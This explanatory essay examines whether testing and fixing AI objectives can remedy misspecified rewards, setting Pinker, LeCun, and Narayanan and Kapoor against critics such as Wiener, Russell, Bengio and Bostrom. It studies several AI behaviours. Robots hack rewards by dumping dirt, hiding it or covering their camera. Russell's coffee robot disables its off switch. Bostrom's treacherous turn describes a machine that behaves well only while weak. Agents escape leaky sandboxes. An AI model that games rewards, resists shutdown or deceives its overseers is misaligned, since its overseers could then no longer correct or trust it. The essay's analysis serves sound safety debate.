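# Test-and-fix iteration as a remedy for misspecified AI objectives, and what it requires

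## What it means to test and fix an AI objective

An AI objective is the quantity that an AI system works to raise or lower, such as the length of a route or the rating people give an answer. Designers sometimes choose a *misspecified objective*, a goal or training signal that rewards something other than what they want. The ordinary remedy is the *test-and-fix loop*, which engineers use for most machines. They build the system, try it, see what goes wrong, change it and try again.

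AI researchers disagree about how far to trust test-and-fix iteration. In a 2019 exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that designers must be able to update an objective whenever bad effects emerge. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, objected to building machines around fixed objectives at all. Both accept that designers will make mistakes, but they disagree about whether designers will keep correcting them in time.

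### Objectives and proxies

A planning system receives a goal and a model of its surroundings, then searches for the most efficient way to reach the goal, as a route finder does when it compares roads. In *reinforcement learning*, by contrast, the system acts, a small program called the reward function returns a number, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make behavior that led to high numbers more likely.

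Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, set out the structure that the two approaches share. Write R for the reward at a single step. The score of a whole run of T steps is the sum

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

and the objective, J, is the average of G over the runs that a given way of behaving tends to produce. A planner's cost is the same sum with a minus sign in front. Training can do no more than raise J. If R pays for the wrong thing, a better learning algorithm will find the wrong thing faster.

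Designers write down the wrong R mostly because the right one is hard to compute. Russell and Norvig (1995) explain the difficulty in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook, in a footnote about a vacuum-cleaning agent. Its designer wants a clean floor, but judging how clean a floor is takes more work than weighing the dirt in the bag, so the designer weighs the dirt. The weight is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

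Proxies are common in practice. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found that 13 based rewards on rules of thumb about driving, despite the textbook advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". One of the 13 used a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages pointless weaving on most roads but also discourages the car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

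Designers choose a proxy because it usually agrees with their actual goal in ordinary cases, but the two can diverge when a system is optimized for the proxy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes an imagined office-cleaning robot whose designer notices that it uses bleach roughly in proportion to how much it cleans. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bottle down the drain. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers meant it to measure.

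### Where a language model gets its objective

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, a second model usually learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. Developers also train the model on tasks that a program can mark, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing code that has to pass tests.

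A wrong signal can enter at any of these points. Text prediction favours what people tend to write, including their errors. Human raters reward what looks right to them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early experiment in which a simulated claw fooled a human observer by hovering in front of a ball it should have grasped. Code can pass its tests without working if it contains the answers the tests check for. In a more minor case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rash of goblin metaphors in ChatGPT to a reward for a playful personality, which gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

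### A wrong objective or a wrong lesson

Some systems misbehave even though their objective is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected the coin in a video game. During training, collecting the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end of the level instead. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralization* for learning a goal that fits the training situations but not later ones.

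The two faults need different repairs, so a designer has to know which one is present. One check is to score the bad behaviour with the reward function. A high score means the objective is wrong, and a low score means the system has learned something other than its objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example of the second fault. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, and its total reward kept falling further below zero. Rewriting the reward function would not fix this, because it already penalised the behaviour.

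More varied training can help instead. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no points. One version trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer runs, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and so collected fewer apples. Another version had the same reward but trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters. It behaved almost identically to an agent trained on the full 200 steps.

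*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that both faults can also occur in one system. If they do, a designer who corrects only the reward will still see part of the problem and may misjudge whether the correction worked.

### Several turns of the loop

Reinforcement learning researchers routinely run the test-and-fix loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes it as a cycle of proposing a reward, training a system on it, evaluating the behaviour and revising the reward. Language models now write many of the proposed rewards. In one run, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot that had to press a button, and the researchers' software trained a separate controller on each. The best controller succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. The software kept the best reward and sent statistics from training on it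 back to the language model, which wrote a revised version.

The textbook vacuum cleaner shows more slowly what each turn involves. Suppose a flat has 100 grams of dirt on the floor and the robot needs an hour to pick it all up. The owner, who also trains the robot, pays it one point per gram collected over an eight-hour day. A robot that cleans the flat and stops earns 100 points. A robot that cleans the flat, tips its bag out on the carpet and starts again earns close to 800. Training favours the second. (Russell and Norvig have their agent bring in a fresh load of dirt each morning, which exploits the same flaw.)

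The owner comes home to a dirty carpet and a log showing that the robot collected nearly 800 grams of dirt from a room that held 100, which suggests it has been dumping dirt and collecting it again. No single line of the robot's program contains the dumping, so the owner can't just delete it and instead changes the reward. The robot still earns a point for each gram it collects, but now loses two for each gram it puts down. If it empties a full bag, it loses 200 points and can earn back only 100 by collecting the dirt again. The owner can tell that the dumping has stopped only after retraining the robot and checking the carpet again.

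Then a plant pot is found tipped over, with its soil spilled. The robot never put that soil down, so the soil is worth a full point per gram under the new reward.

The owner could add a penalty for plant pots, and later one for ashtrays, but it is better to follow the textbook and reward the result. The robot now loses a point for every minute its camera shows dirt on the floor, so it no longer gains by spilling soil. But it can also avoid losing points by closing its eyes, as Amodei and colleagues observe of their own cleaning robot. The owner then moves the camera to the ceiling, out of the robot's reach, and the robot hides the dirt from it by sweeping it under the rug.

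After four rewards, the owner still has not managed to write down the real aim, which is a clean flat with nothing broken or hidden. But each round has removed one way of scoring well without cleaning, and eventually the easiest way left to score well may be to clean. This is the hope behind test-and-fix iteration, and it is reasonable because the owner does not have to get the reward right on the first attempt.

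### Three conditions

The owner succeeds partly because they look at the carpet. If the robot instead cleaned a warehouse at night, nobody ever went in, and the owner saw only the points, a score of 800 would look like a very good night's work. Correction depends on *observable failure*, meaning that the people who can correct a failure notice it and can trace it to its cause in time to act.

Watching a robot is also not always enough to judge whether it succeeded. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a study in which two of its researchers watched recordings of simulated robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on simple manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks in which a robot assists a patient. Success in these tasks can depend on things a video does not show, such as force. One controller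 scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than three kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The study is small, with only two raters, but the difficulty does not depend on the exact figures.

Test-and-fix iteration also requires *reversible harm*, meaning harm that is small or repairable enough that those affected survive it and the designers can still correct the objective. A robot's owner can remove dirt from a carpet with another hour of vacuuming but can't undo a broken vase. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. An agent can do permanent damage and still earn its full reward. In one of the test environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the reward concerns only reaching a goal, while a separate performance score subtracts 5 points if the agent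 leaves a box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, positions that the designers count as irreversible.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to isolating this condition. Their agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. As it became good at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of its simulated worlds and then earned almost nothing for a long period. Eventually the trees recovered and the agent learned to chop sustainably. The researchers also ran versions in which the minimum regrowth rate was zero. The agent again cut down every tree, and this time further learning could not bring them back. The reward was sound in both cases, which differed in whether the trees could grow back after the agent had cut them all down.

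The remaining condition is that the tests must also cover what later agents can do. Suppose our owner, satisfied with the fourth reward and the secured rug, buys a new robot with an arm and trains it on the same reward. The new robot can reach the ceiling camera, which the old one could not. The earlier tests were correct, but they covered only what the old robot could do. Amodei and colleagues expect that, in general, the chance that a workable hack exists grows with the agent's complexity and the range of strategies open to it.

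A new setting can have the same effect as a new robot. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) notes that designers check a reward against the situations they think of, and that agents inevitably meet others. A robot that learned to clean offices may be dangerous on a factory floor. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) identifies the underlying assumption that the environment either stays stable over time or changes without altering what the reward means. Test results carry over only under *stable test conditions*, where the system, its behaviour and its surroundings stay similar enough to those in the test.

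Meeting one of the three conditions can partly make up for failing another. An owner worried about the vases can train the robot in a mock-up of the flat filled with cheap ones. It then matters less that damage in the real flat would be permanent, provided the mock-up resembles the flat. If damage is always cheap to repair, noticing it a week late is only a nuisance. The situation is serious when several conditions fail together, as when a much more capable system does lasting damage in a setting that no test reproduced, and nobody notices until the damage is done.

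In 2016 Amodei and colleagues judged that designers of the relatively simple systems of the time could often correct such faults "without too much harm as part of an iterative development process". They added that the faults often go unnoticed in larger systems, and that the problem may get worse as rewards become more complicated and agents act over longer periods. Whether testing and fixing remains an adequate remedy depends on which of these conditions hold as learned systems become more capable.

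## Why Pinker and LeCun expect faults to be found and fixed

People who trust the test-and-fix loop claim that people will notice bad objectives and replace them, just as they have found and fixed faults in other dangerous machines for more than a century. They do not usually claim that designers will choose good objectives. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, and Yann LeCun have defended this view since the late 2010s. Pinker argues mainly from the nature of intelligence and from the way societies manage dangerous technology, and LeCun argues from engineering practice. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added an argument about institutions.

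### Pinker on runaway goals

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay in the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, Pinker considers stories about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal regardless of the consequences. In one, a machine whose goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. In another, a machine whose goal is to make paper clips turns everything within reach into them, including people.

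Pinker calls these stories "self-refuting" because they depend on two unlikely combinations. The designers must be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The machine must be clever enough to rewire human brains but too dim to understand an ordinary request.

Developers also rely on testing to make a system capable, which strengthens the point about the designers. The button-pressing robot got its working reward that way, and a laboratory that never checked what its systems did would probably not build a powerful one. But this only shows that developers will test for something, and their tests may still miss faults. The owner of the vacuum cleaner tested every reward and still ended up with dirt under the rug.

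Pinker thinks intelligence consists of balancing competing aims and working out what a speaker means. He does not see the balancing as an extra feature that a careless engineer could leave out. On this view, a machine that floods a town to keep the water level steady lacks an ability it would need to be dangerous. If he is right, developers should also see such blunders in small matters long before anyone puts the machine in control of a dam.

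Language models support much of this argument. They learn from human writing, and they generally do not take requests as literally as a genie would. Someone who asks a chatbot for the quickest way to empty a flat, for example, does not have to rule out burning it down.

But a machine can understand a request without having the goal of fulfilling it. In the same essay, Pinker answers the fear that clever machines would want to dominate people by saying that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence", so a machine can be very smart without wanting power. This is a good answer to that fear, but it weakens his other argument. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine could know that nobody wants the town flooded and still have a goal that the flood serves.

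The two arguments are compatible for a machine whose goal is to do what its user means, because better understanding then leads to better behaviour. They are harder to combine for a machine trained on a proxy, because its faults may not come from misunderstanding an instruction, as with the video-game agent that ignored the coin.

### The argument from accident rates

Pinker's other main argument is about feedback in society, and it does not depend on a theory of intelligence. His essay is a tribute to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. Wiener treated laws, customs and the media as ways for a society to learn about its mistakes and correct them.

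Pinker's example is accident prevention. In the early twentieth century, Western societies tolerated rates of death and injury in factories, homes and transport that would now cause an outcry. Governments and engineers then used accident statistics to write regulations, add safety devices and change designs. Death rates in all three areas have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, from their peaks in the first half of that century. Pinker thinks people who imagine engineers handing the world over to an untested machine ignore this history.

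This is the test-and-fix loop on the scale of a whole society. Unlike the argument from clever designers, it can also handle careless ones, because a manufacturer who skips the tests still has to deal with inspectors and courts. But the statistics that guided the repairs were counts of people already killed or hurt in accidents. The record is therefore evidence only of how well societies learn from accidents that most of their members survive.

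Pinker also gives reasons to expect there will be time to learn. Developers build AI incrementally, he argues, and keep adjusting it for safety as well as performance. A machine can't become all-knowing by running its program faster, because it has to test its ideas against the world, one subject at a time and at the pace of real events. It would also need people to build its processors and supply its power.

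Pinker has held this position through several years of rapid change in AI. In 2023 he complained that discussions of AI as an existential threat were "unmoored" from the history of technology, among other subjects (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). He thought the people having these discussions were stacking one dubious assumption on another. The dispute is partly about method, since Pinker gives more weight to the record of past technologies than to a chain of reasoning about a machine that does not yet exist.

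In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined and restated his arguments in writing. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes the argument most relevant to gradual development, which is that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can gain knowledge of the world "only by observation and experimentation". If so, a machine would have to try things out, not just think, to get from harmless to all-powerful, and that gives people a chance to notice.

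Alexander replies that his argument requires only that each generation of models is more capable than the last and that models eventually overtake people, not that any machine is all-knowing. He adds that Pinker has doubted this progress since 2019, a period in which models went from being unable to add one trophy and two trophies to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

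Pinker's 2019 essay described AI as confined to narrow, well-defined tasks that needed no abstract reasoning. That description is now badly out of date, which counts against his forecasting but less against his confidence in testing. Since 2019, developers have released, watched and revised a series of models, each better than the one before. This is roughly the process he described, although it ran much faster than he expected and so left less time for each repair.

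In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), Pinker distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. His example of doom is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligent AI waits until its makers seem to have solved the problem of controlling it, and later kills almost everyone. Unlike in the paper clip story, the people in this scenario check the machine, and the machine understands them well enough to wait. The charge of self-refutation does not apply to it, so a defender of testing needs some other reason to think that real systems would not behave this way or that developers would catch them.

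One possible reason for Pinker's confidence is that humans control the chips and electricity AI depends on. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of his exchange with Alexander, describes Pinker as treating this dependence as insurance against an apocalypse. The review also mentions a list of safeguards, including liability for harm, and says that both men want AI regulated but not banned. On this account, Pinker thinks the kinds of safety rules that worked for other technologies will work for AI too.

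### LeCun on objectives that people can change

LeCun reaches a similar conclusion from engineering practice. The 2019 exchange on Facebook began when he shared an article in which he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. Russell objected that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

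In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun replies that the robot would have no more reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He argues that competent designers would include safeguards in its objective from the start and could also add new terms when it did something unforeseen. If these measures failed, people could attack the machine physically or build a second machine to stop it. He compares the worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but assumes that somebody would build such a car.

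The ability to add new terms is the part that amounts to test-and-fix iteration. Later in the thread, LeCun set it out as four points on which he thought he and Russell might agree:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objectives must therefore be updatable.
- People must update them whenever bad effects emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through interaction, much as adults teach children, without reprogramming the machine.

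LeCun's example was Facebook, where he then worked. The company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited the spread of clickbait and favoured posts that friends shared. LeCun considered this an unremarkable case of people correcting side effects as they appeared. Russell replied that it proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

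Both readings are fair. The episode shows that a company can replace the objective of a system that reaches billions of people, but it leaves open how much harm the old objectives had done and whether the new ones were right.

LeCun expects AI to be easier to correct than people or corporations. Laws and schooling influence people from the outside, through punishment and approval, whereas engineers can change a machine's objective directly. This advantage depends on the kind of machine. LeCun noted in the thread that developers trained the systems of the time in advance, and the finished systems carried out their tasks "with no regards to the objective". This largely applies to language models too. Editing the reward function behind a finished chatbot has no effect until the developer trains the model again, and the result depends on what the model learns from that training. Direct editing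 would suit a machine that uses its objective while it runs, the kind LeCun proposes to build, with guardrails inside the objective.

He wrote that there will be mistakes, as there were when early jetliners lost wings, early cars had no seat belts and roads had no speed limits. Aircraft engineers had to change a structure, car makers had to add a device, and governments had to restrict drivers. A bad AI objective might similarly need a new reward, an extra safeguard or a rule about where people may use the system, so someone other than the person who made the mistake could fix it.

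LeCun thought that he and Russell perhaps disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing systems that are powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence and have badly designed, "(somehow) un-modifiable" objectives. He had already granted that designers will get objectives wrong, but he doubted that such power or unmodifiable objectives would arise by accident. He wrote that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

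People could end up with a machine they can't change even though nobody sets out to build one, so the puzzlement behind "somehow" is reasonable. The machine might prevent the change, its owners might profit from leaving it alone, or copies might spread to people who don't want to update them. Bengio added in the same thread that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes become more damaging and leave less time to react. An objective that could eventually be changed is still dangerous if the people in charge can't change it before the damage is done.

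### The turbojet comparison

LeCun also wrote in 2019 that, until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, debates about controlling one were like arguments about "the sex of angels". From 2023 he combined this point with the comparison to aircraft. He told the BBC that June that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had built a turbojet by then, and engineers later made them extremely reliable.

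In a May 2024 post on X, LeCun moved the date in his turbojet comparison to 1925 and described aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at close to the speed of sound. He wrote that decades of careful engineering and repeated refinement made these aircraft safe, without any magic recipe. He used the comparison again in June 2026, in a reply to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama.

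The comparison combines two separate claims. The first is that engineers make a dangerous technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. The second is that safety work is premature before anyone has a design. Someone could accept the first and still want safety research to start early, or agree that the research was premature in 2019 and still doubt that refinement will be enough to make AI safe.

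The claim about refinement describes aviation after decades of service. It applies to AI if developers also have decades to find and fix faults, and if the accidents in that time are small enough that society can still learn from them. A plane crash kills the people on board and some on the ground, but investigators and the manufacturer can still find the fault and correct it in the rest of the fleet.

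The claim about timing is sensible, since nobody in 1930 could have run endurance tests on a turbojet, but it stops applying once a design exists. In 2019, LeCun could say that nobody had a good design for a machine that invents new strategies to pursue its objective in the real world. By 2026, companies were running AI agents that did this. When Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking the company Hugging Face, he called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and system design. Whatever caused the incidents, researchers can now study the agents involved.

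LeCun could answer that these agents are not the machines people fear, since he believes AI needs a different kind of system to understand the physical world. That would defend the claim about timing but weaken the claim about refinement. If the dangerous machines have a new design, some of the experience gained from years of fixing chatbots will carry over, but much of the refinement will have to start again.

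LeCun's claim about timing is also hard to reconcile with his rule that objectives must be updatable. That rule is a safety requirement that designers have to meet before anything goes wrong. So LeCun accepts that some safety work comes before experience, which leaves open how much.

At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun argued against the heads of leading American AI companies, who were calling for slower development. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports him saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. This is a bolder claim than the 2023 comparison, which was a forecast that engineers would make AI safe as they had made turbojets safe.

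He ruled out a sudden takeover because AI evolves gradually and in many fields at once. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers. But he added that future robots will need a completely new kind of AI to do things nobody trained them to do. Such robots would be more useful but also harder to test, because they will do some things their developers have not tested.

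### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Neither Pinker nor LeCun explains in much detail who would do the testing at each stage, or why the testers would wait for the results. Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton University offer an answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform society, but will do so over decades and through institutions that people control.

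They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve very quickly, but adoption is slower because organisations have to change the way they work. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where errors are most dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer reported good results, but the tool missed about two thirds of cases in use. This supports their point that a tool can do well in development and still fail in use, which gives buyers reason to be careful. It also shows that such care has limits, since hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers exposed the problem.

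The essay applies the same reasoning to misspecified objectives. Suppose someone sends a robot to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips. Its owner would switch it off and its makers would redesign it. A system has to do well in many small jobs like this before anyone trusts it with a large one, so a system that took instructions too literally would fail long before it controlled anything important. Pinker says that designers would not be so foolish as to give control to an untested system, and Narayanan and Kapoor explain why customers and regulators would not let them.

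They also consider systems that behave well during evaluation but badly later. They see this as an engineering problem, though an important one, and think developers should work on it both before and after release.

Their safeguard works best when the people who grant a system more power have seen it do similar work. It works less well for harm that does not depend on adoption. For example, an AI agent with internet access can cause damage before any organisation has changed its working practices. LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the 2026 incidents were supposed to be in sandboxes, closed environments for containing them, and that the sandboxes leaked. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against such failures, because they happen on the developer's side.

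In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified the limits of their thesis in a list of points they agreed on with several *AI 2027* authors. Both groups accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can do, and that AI this capable would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future. They still disagree about how likely that is. The case for ordinary correction therefore rests partly on a forecast of how soon such systems will arrive.

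### The argument, premise by premise

Pinker, LeCun, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress different points, but their arguments can be combined into one:

1. Designers will sometimes choose bad objectives and can't foresee all the effects. *Empirical, and both sides accept it.*
2. AI systems gain capability, or power over the world, in steps small enough that a serious fault first appears where people can survive the harm. *Empirical.*
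3. Developers, customers and regulators test each system, and withhold important powers until it has done well with lesser ones. *Empirical, and mostly about institutions.*
4. A fault that would be disastrous in a powerful system shows itself in those tests or in that limited use. *Empirical, though Pinker supports it partly with a conceptual claim about what intelligence is.*
5. When people find a fault, they are able to change the system, and the change removes the fault. *Empirical.*
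6. The people who are able to make the change have enough reason to make it in time. *Empirical.*
7. The harm that occurs before each repair is an acceptable price for the technology. *A value judgement.*
8. Therefore, ordinary testing and correction is an adequate remedy for misspecified objectives. *The conclusion.*

Almost all the questions here are factual. Pinker's claim about the meaning of intelligence can make premise 4 more plausible but can't establish it, because a system may understand what people want and still have learned to pursue something else. His accident statistics mainly support premises 3 and 6, since they show that societies test machines and act on what they learn. LeCun's point about editing objectives directly supports premise 5.

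Premise 2 matters most because it determines how reliable the other premises have to be. If the steps are small, a missed fault, a failed repair or a company's late response leads to a limited accident, and the designers get another try. If the steps are large, the tests and repairs may have to succeed the first time, so a record of usually succeeding is much less reassuring.

The defenders also rely on different versions of premise 2. Pinker and LeCun expect capability to grow gradually, while Narayanan and Kapoor allow for sudden advances in capability but expect adoption to be gradual. A sudden jump in what models can do would be a problem for LeCun's version but not necessarily for Narayanan and Kapoor's. Their version is more vulnerable to a company giving a new model broad access to its computers the week the model comes out.

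## Why critics expect test-and-fix to fail when it matters most

Most critics of this argument accept it for cars. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives reasons why the loop works there. A crash test is a fairly good guide to a real crash. Test drives on quiet roads will probably reveal a faulty steering wheel. If a fault still gets through, the worst case is usually a handful of accidents, followed by a recall and a redesign.

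Critics think advanced AI will lack some of these advantages, but they disagree about which. Some describe a system that deceives its makers, while others assume only that it works quickly or that nobody knows what to look for.

### Machines that act before anyone can step in

The oldest of these warnings comes from Norbert Wiener, whose theory of feedback Pinker's essay celebrates. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses programs that learned to play draughts by studying records of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener worried that people would understand such machines too late, after the machines had finished the job.

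Correcting a machine takes information as well as the power to act. Wiener compares the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which patients have healthy muscles but can't stand because they can't feel what position they are in. Similarly, a working off switch doesn't help an operator if the machine moves too fast for anyone to tell when to use it. Wiener also describes an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum production. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted the business.

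Wiener's warning applies to machines whose actions are too fast and irrevocable for people to intervene in time. People who start such a machine, he wrote, had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Norbert Wiener's example of a learning machine that decides when to fire missiles fits this criticism best. Nobody could train the machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity. Weapons would also change so much in the meantime that the early experience would no longer apply. The designers would have to use war games as a proxy, with no safe way to find out what was wrong with them. If the scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

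Engineers can try to keep the condition in Wiener's warning from applying by slowing a machine down, requiring approval before irrevocable steps, or having a simple program watch it at machine speed. The bottle factory needs only a rule that stops the line when the warehouse is full, which is much easier to write than a complete statement of what the owner wants. But somebody has to foresee that the warehouse could fill up, and each pause for approval slows the machine. Wiener's argument is therefore most worrying where competing owners would lose out by waiting.

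### The coffee robot's off switch

Wiener's factory does nothing to prevent its owner from stopping it, but in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Stuart Russell describes a machine that has a reason to interfere. In his toy problem, a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person will switch it off first with probability p, unless the robot presses a button that disables that person. If the coffee is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if the robot has no fear of death or desire for power.

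Tony Zador replied that attacking people would be risky for a real robot because they would retaliate. To add this risk to Russell's problem, let q be the chance that the attempt fails and the robot never delivers the coffee. Pressing is worth 1 − q, so the robot presses only if q is smaller than p. If p, the chance of being switched off, is 1% and q is 5%, pressing is worth 0.95 and not pressing is worth 0.99, so the robot leaves the person alone.

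Zador is right about that robot. But if its makers improve its planning and strength until the chance of failure falls to 0.1%, pressing becomes worth 0.999, and the robot presses. Its objective has not changed, and the earlier tests correctly showed how it behaved at the time.

LeCun's answer was to put safeguards into the objective. This works in the toy problem, where the robot can gain at most p by pressing, so any penalty larger than p outweighs the gain. Outside the toy problem, it is hard to list everything that needs a penalty. Zador suggested that an omnipotent robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that designers were trying to avoid that too. Another participant, Richard Mallah, argued that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong commercial reasons to sell AI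 before it is safe enough.

The argument applies to machines that plan ahead in pursuit of a fixed objective. An agent that runs a company's computers for a month has more to protect than a chatbot that answers one question and stops. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about their objective and therefore avoid disturbing things whose value is unknown.

He also thought Facebook had to change its objective only because it had deployed a wrong one. He argued that people couldn't switch the system off because it still belonged to a corporation with its own fixed objective, profit.

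Russell also rejected LeCun's claim that existential threats have to be designed as such. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, but by Russell's account they began planning for global warming five decades earlier and defeated efforts to deal with it. LeCun regarded such cases as problems of law and economics, not of AI. He may be right, but the example still counts against premise 6 of the defenders' argument, that the people able to fix a fault will have enough reason to do it in time. People knew the fault and its cause, but those best placed to correct it profited from leaving it alone.

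### Larger mistakes and less time

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, did much to moderate the exchange. He wrote that mistakes did limited, local damage when only individual people made them. He was concerned that as organisations and machines become more powerful, the smarter ones find it easier to exploit the gap between a rule and its purpose, and that each exploit does more harm and leaves people less time to react.

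Earlier in the thread, Bengio had raised the possibility that future AI systems might foil people's attempts to give them safe objectives. LeCun replied that people could then build equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one neural network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the other network continues, that network ends up repeatedly producing the same kind of image because it gets past the discriminator. A machine that supervises another machine can therefore have the same weakness as the vacuum cleaner's owner, whose rewards always left some way to cheat. Bengio did not call the problem hopeless and treated it as a subject for research.

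He also suggested that the two sides might accept different levels of risk. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, and Russell was not. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious design fault would be very good for a new car. If the failure would kill everyone alive, the same odds amount to about eight million expected deaths. Better tests could change the estimated risk, but people would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

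### Good behaviour while weak

Critics can accept Pinker's reason for optimism, that a brilliant machine would not misread what people ask of it, and still expect test-and-fix to fail. Two systems trained on human ratings could understand their users equally well but have different aims. One might aim to do what users want, and the other to get high ratings. Both would do good work whenever raters could check it, and both would score higher as their understanding improved. They would behave differently only where raters couldn't see the result or couldn't do anything about it. A tester who confirms that a system understands people therefore still doesn't know which aim it has.

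Pinker's defenders could answer that a system which already understands people's wishes should be easier to train to fulfil them. That is plausible, and it may help explain why chatbots are usually cooperative. But when the ratings used in training diverge from people's wishes, training reinforces the behaviour that is rated highly.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of this failure, which he called the *treacherous turn*. A machine with the wrong goal behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or retrain it. Once nobody can stop it, it pursues the goal. Bostrom imagines years in which driverless vehicles and robots have accidents, smarter versions have fewer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Test-and-fix works throughout this period, and the conclusion is correct until the machines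 are smart enough to do better by not cooperating.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, make a similar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, gives a human example. Before making a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country, people could make him the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job. As mock dictator, Bob would never face the choices that matter, such as whether to order the army to intimidate parliament.

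The critics' argument doesn't require a machine to spend years deceiving people, although some critics expect that to happen. Bob doesn't have to be plotting anything during the trial, and neither does the coffee robot. The robot leaves its off switch alone because interfering isn't worth the risk, and it interferes when the odds improve.

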